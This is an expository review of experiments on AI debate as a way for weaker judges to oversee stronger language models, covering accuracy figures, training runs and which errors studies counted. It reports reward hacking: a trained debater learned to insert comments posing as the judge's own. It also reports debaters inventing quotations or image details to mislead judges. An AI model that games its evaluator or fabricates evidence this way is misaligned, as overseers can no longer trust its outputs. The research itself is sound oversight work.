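Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that AI debate helped judges answer questions about a story they could not read. The debaters, including GPT-4-Turbo, could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it. Without the story or a debate, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. Judges also became more accurate as the experimenters made the debaters more persuasive. However, the model judges preferred longer arguments, were swayed by the order of the answers and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite warnings.

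Letting a judge check facts can even make its decisions worse. In a 2026 experiment, Llama models debated questions about three invented continents. The debaters had a page-long description of each continent, while the judge could only query another model about whether the description supported a particular statement. A judge with 70 billion parameters sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates when allowed no queries and 9.4% when allowed two. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 18.6% and 26.1%. The smaller judge usually went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant statement and then siding with the debater who had made it. The larger one more often checked a true statement by the honest debater and got the wrong answer.

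Some debates are about material that can't be quoted, such as images. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debated questions about images before a judge who couldn't see the images. The paper warns that an eloquent model can mislead such a judge by inventing details.

### Judges who see everything but reason less well

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer on every task. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports no significant advantage over asking the judge directly. This suggests that much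 of the gain in the reading experiments came from debaters giving the judge evidence from the text.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were about as successful as less capable ones. This is reassuring about the risk from persuasive debaters, but the experiment assumed that both debaters would really argue against each other.

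In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for conditions under which debate helps. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples. A critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

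The last column shows how many points debate added to macro-F1, a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |
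| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had verified the solution 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

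After the critic's first statement, further arguments made almost no difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. So the gain came from a second opinion, not from narrowing the disagreement to a smaller question. A reader also objected that the critic could agree with the proposer, which made the set-up more like grading with an assistant than adversarial debate.

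Debate modestly improved human judges' accuracy in experiments by Carro and colleagues. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific development, such as mirror life, and another copy argued for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges weren't experts, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. They picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With one adviser instead of two debaters, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't a significant change.

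Debate was better than one adviser in this experiment, but 42% of the verdicts after a debate were still wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 1.0).

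The model judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could have been chance.

### Debaters trained to win

The exposure argument assumes that training will teach debaters to find errors, which experiments with untrained debaters can't test. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about QuALITY stories. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. The judges could see only the quotations the debaters chose to reveal, so the debaters might have improved mainly at finding the right passage.

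*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Google DeepMind researchers, tested debate without hidden text. The researchers trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice, who solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It read everything except the debaters' private reasoning and decided whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers didn't train the judge, and the debaters' rewards didn't depend on the true answers.

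Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. She inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained them. The judge accepted more solutions, even though fewer were correct. Its written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for matching the true answers. After the peak, her accuracy held up with Bob but fell without him. This matters more in practice than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training on questions without known answers.

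Debate also worked when the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she complied, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But she also learned to ignore it without Bob, and a written instruction is much easier to train away than a habit of deception learned in earlier training.

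In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited their length. Even with the limit, he learned to complain about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, Bob easily swayed it by inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised her accuracy, so an extra round can help when the judge can't solve the problem itself.

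The researchers also tested whether Bob could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. He learned to do this well when they rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. A debater may therefore know that a solution is wrong and still struggle to convince the judge.

In the 2026 training experiment where the critic saved its attack for its final turn, the proposer's answers to mathematics problems became more accurate while the judge's verdicts got worse. More accurate answers after training therefore don't show that the judge's verdicts are reliable.

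Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a stand-in for training that needs less compute. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side picked its most convincing attempt out of a given number. On programming problems, picking solutions that convinced the judge made the chosen solutions less accurate when there was no critic, but more accurate when there was one. Letting the proposer reply helped further on programming and visual puzzles, but hurt accuracy on mathematical proofs written in Lean.

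Choosing the most convincing criticisms, however, made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where critics that weren't trained alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Both results could be right if an untrained critic is good enough at first but fails once the proposer has had a long time to learn its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment picked from at most 20 attempts, so its method might not show this failure. The group also turned off the models' private reasoning, which made it harder for critics to find real flaws before they started writing.

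### Which errors the experiments counted

Most of these studies report how often the judge was right. When one debater defends a correct answer and the other a wrong one, a judge who chooses wrongly accepts a false claim and rejects a true one. The judge's accuracy can't show whether the honest debater failed to expose a false claim or exposed it and the judge ignored the rebuttal.

| Study | What it measured |
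|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Final accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues | Final accuracy and the reasons for judges' mistakes |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Final accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | Accuracy before and after the debate, and changes of mind in both directions |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Wrong solutions accepted and correct solutions rejected, counted separately |
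| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Accuracy of Alice's answers, and how closely verdicts tracked the truth |
| Arcadia Alignment | Accuracy of the selected solutions and how often they won |
| Guan and Hou | Accuracy of probability estimates for individual subclaims |

Elasky and colleagues come closest to measuring what happens to unrefuted claims. In the three pairings where debate helped, adding a critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its rejection of correct ones stayed about the same. The critics erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, and the judges' scores stayed within three points of the critics'. The judge was therefore likely to accept a wrong solution that the critic missed, as expected under the exposure argument when its second premise fails.

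Judges also rejected true claims because of false attacks. Bob defeated many true claims this way before the DeepMind researchers limited the length of his criticisms. In the experiment with the last-turn attacks, most of the decline in the judge's reliability came from rejecting correct solutions. Counting only the false claims a judge accepted would have missed this, because a judge who rejects everything never accepts a false claim.

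### Why skill at arithmetic isn't verification

None of these studies made debaters split a long calculation into parts and follow one part down to a step the judge could check, though the debaters in Guan and Hou's experiment and in the 2019 physics debates did break up other kinds of arguments.

Other researchers left this structure out. Anthropic (2023) described a design where the judge evaluates the whole conversation without having to focus on one disputed point. This was meant to make debate less brittle, but it makes some questions extremely resource-intensive, and perhaps impossible, to settle. The DeepMind researchers asked Alice to write her solutions in numbered steps but had no critic attack them. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting problems into simpler subclaims.

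Good results on mathematics problems can't fill this gap, because the judge may be able to do the mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the DeepMind problems by itself. In the debate about the list, Alice loses once the judge finds that 8 and 6 don't make 15. But in the DeepMind experiment, Alice wins if her final answer is right, even if her reasoning is wrong, so a judge that finds a mistake may still have to solve the whole problem. The researchers acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

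The debaters' skill can be just as misleading. Suppose Alice adds up 99 lists in 100 correctly, and the judge accepts every total without looking at it. The final accuracy is 99%, but every false total goes unrefuted. If Alice made fewer mistakes, the accuracy would rise further, but the judge would be no more likely to catch a false total.

To test the protocol, experimenters would have to give Alice a false total in some debates and a true one in others, on lists too long for the judge to add. Alice would have to split every disputed sum, and the judge would check only whether her figures added up. The experimenters would then count how often false totals survived and how often true ones lost. They could also replace Bob with a critic who picks halves at random, to measure how much Bob's choices contribute.

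Such a test could fail even if Bob is good at arithmetic. Suppose Alice always confines her error to one half, and Bob picks the false half 95% of the time. For a list of 1,024 numbers, he has to choose nine times, so he reaches the false pair in about 63% of debates. For a list of 2²⁰ numbers, he has to choose 19 times, and his success rate falls to about 38%, or about 83% if he is 99% accurate per choice. Bob would do very well on a benchmark of short sums at either level of accuracy, but his score wouldn't measure how often he can trace a false total to the false pair.
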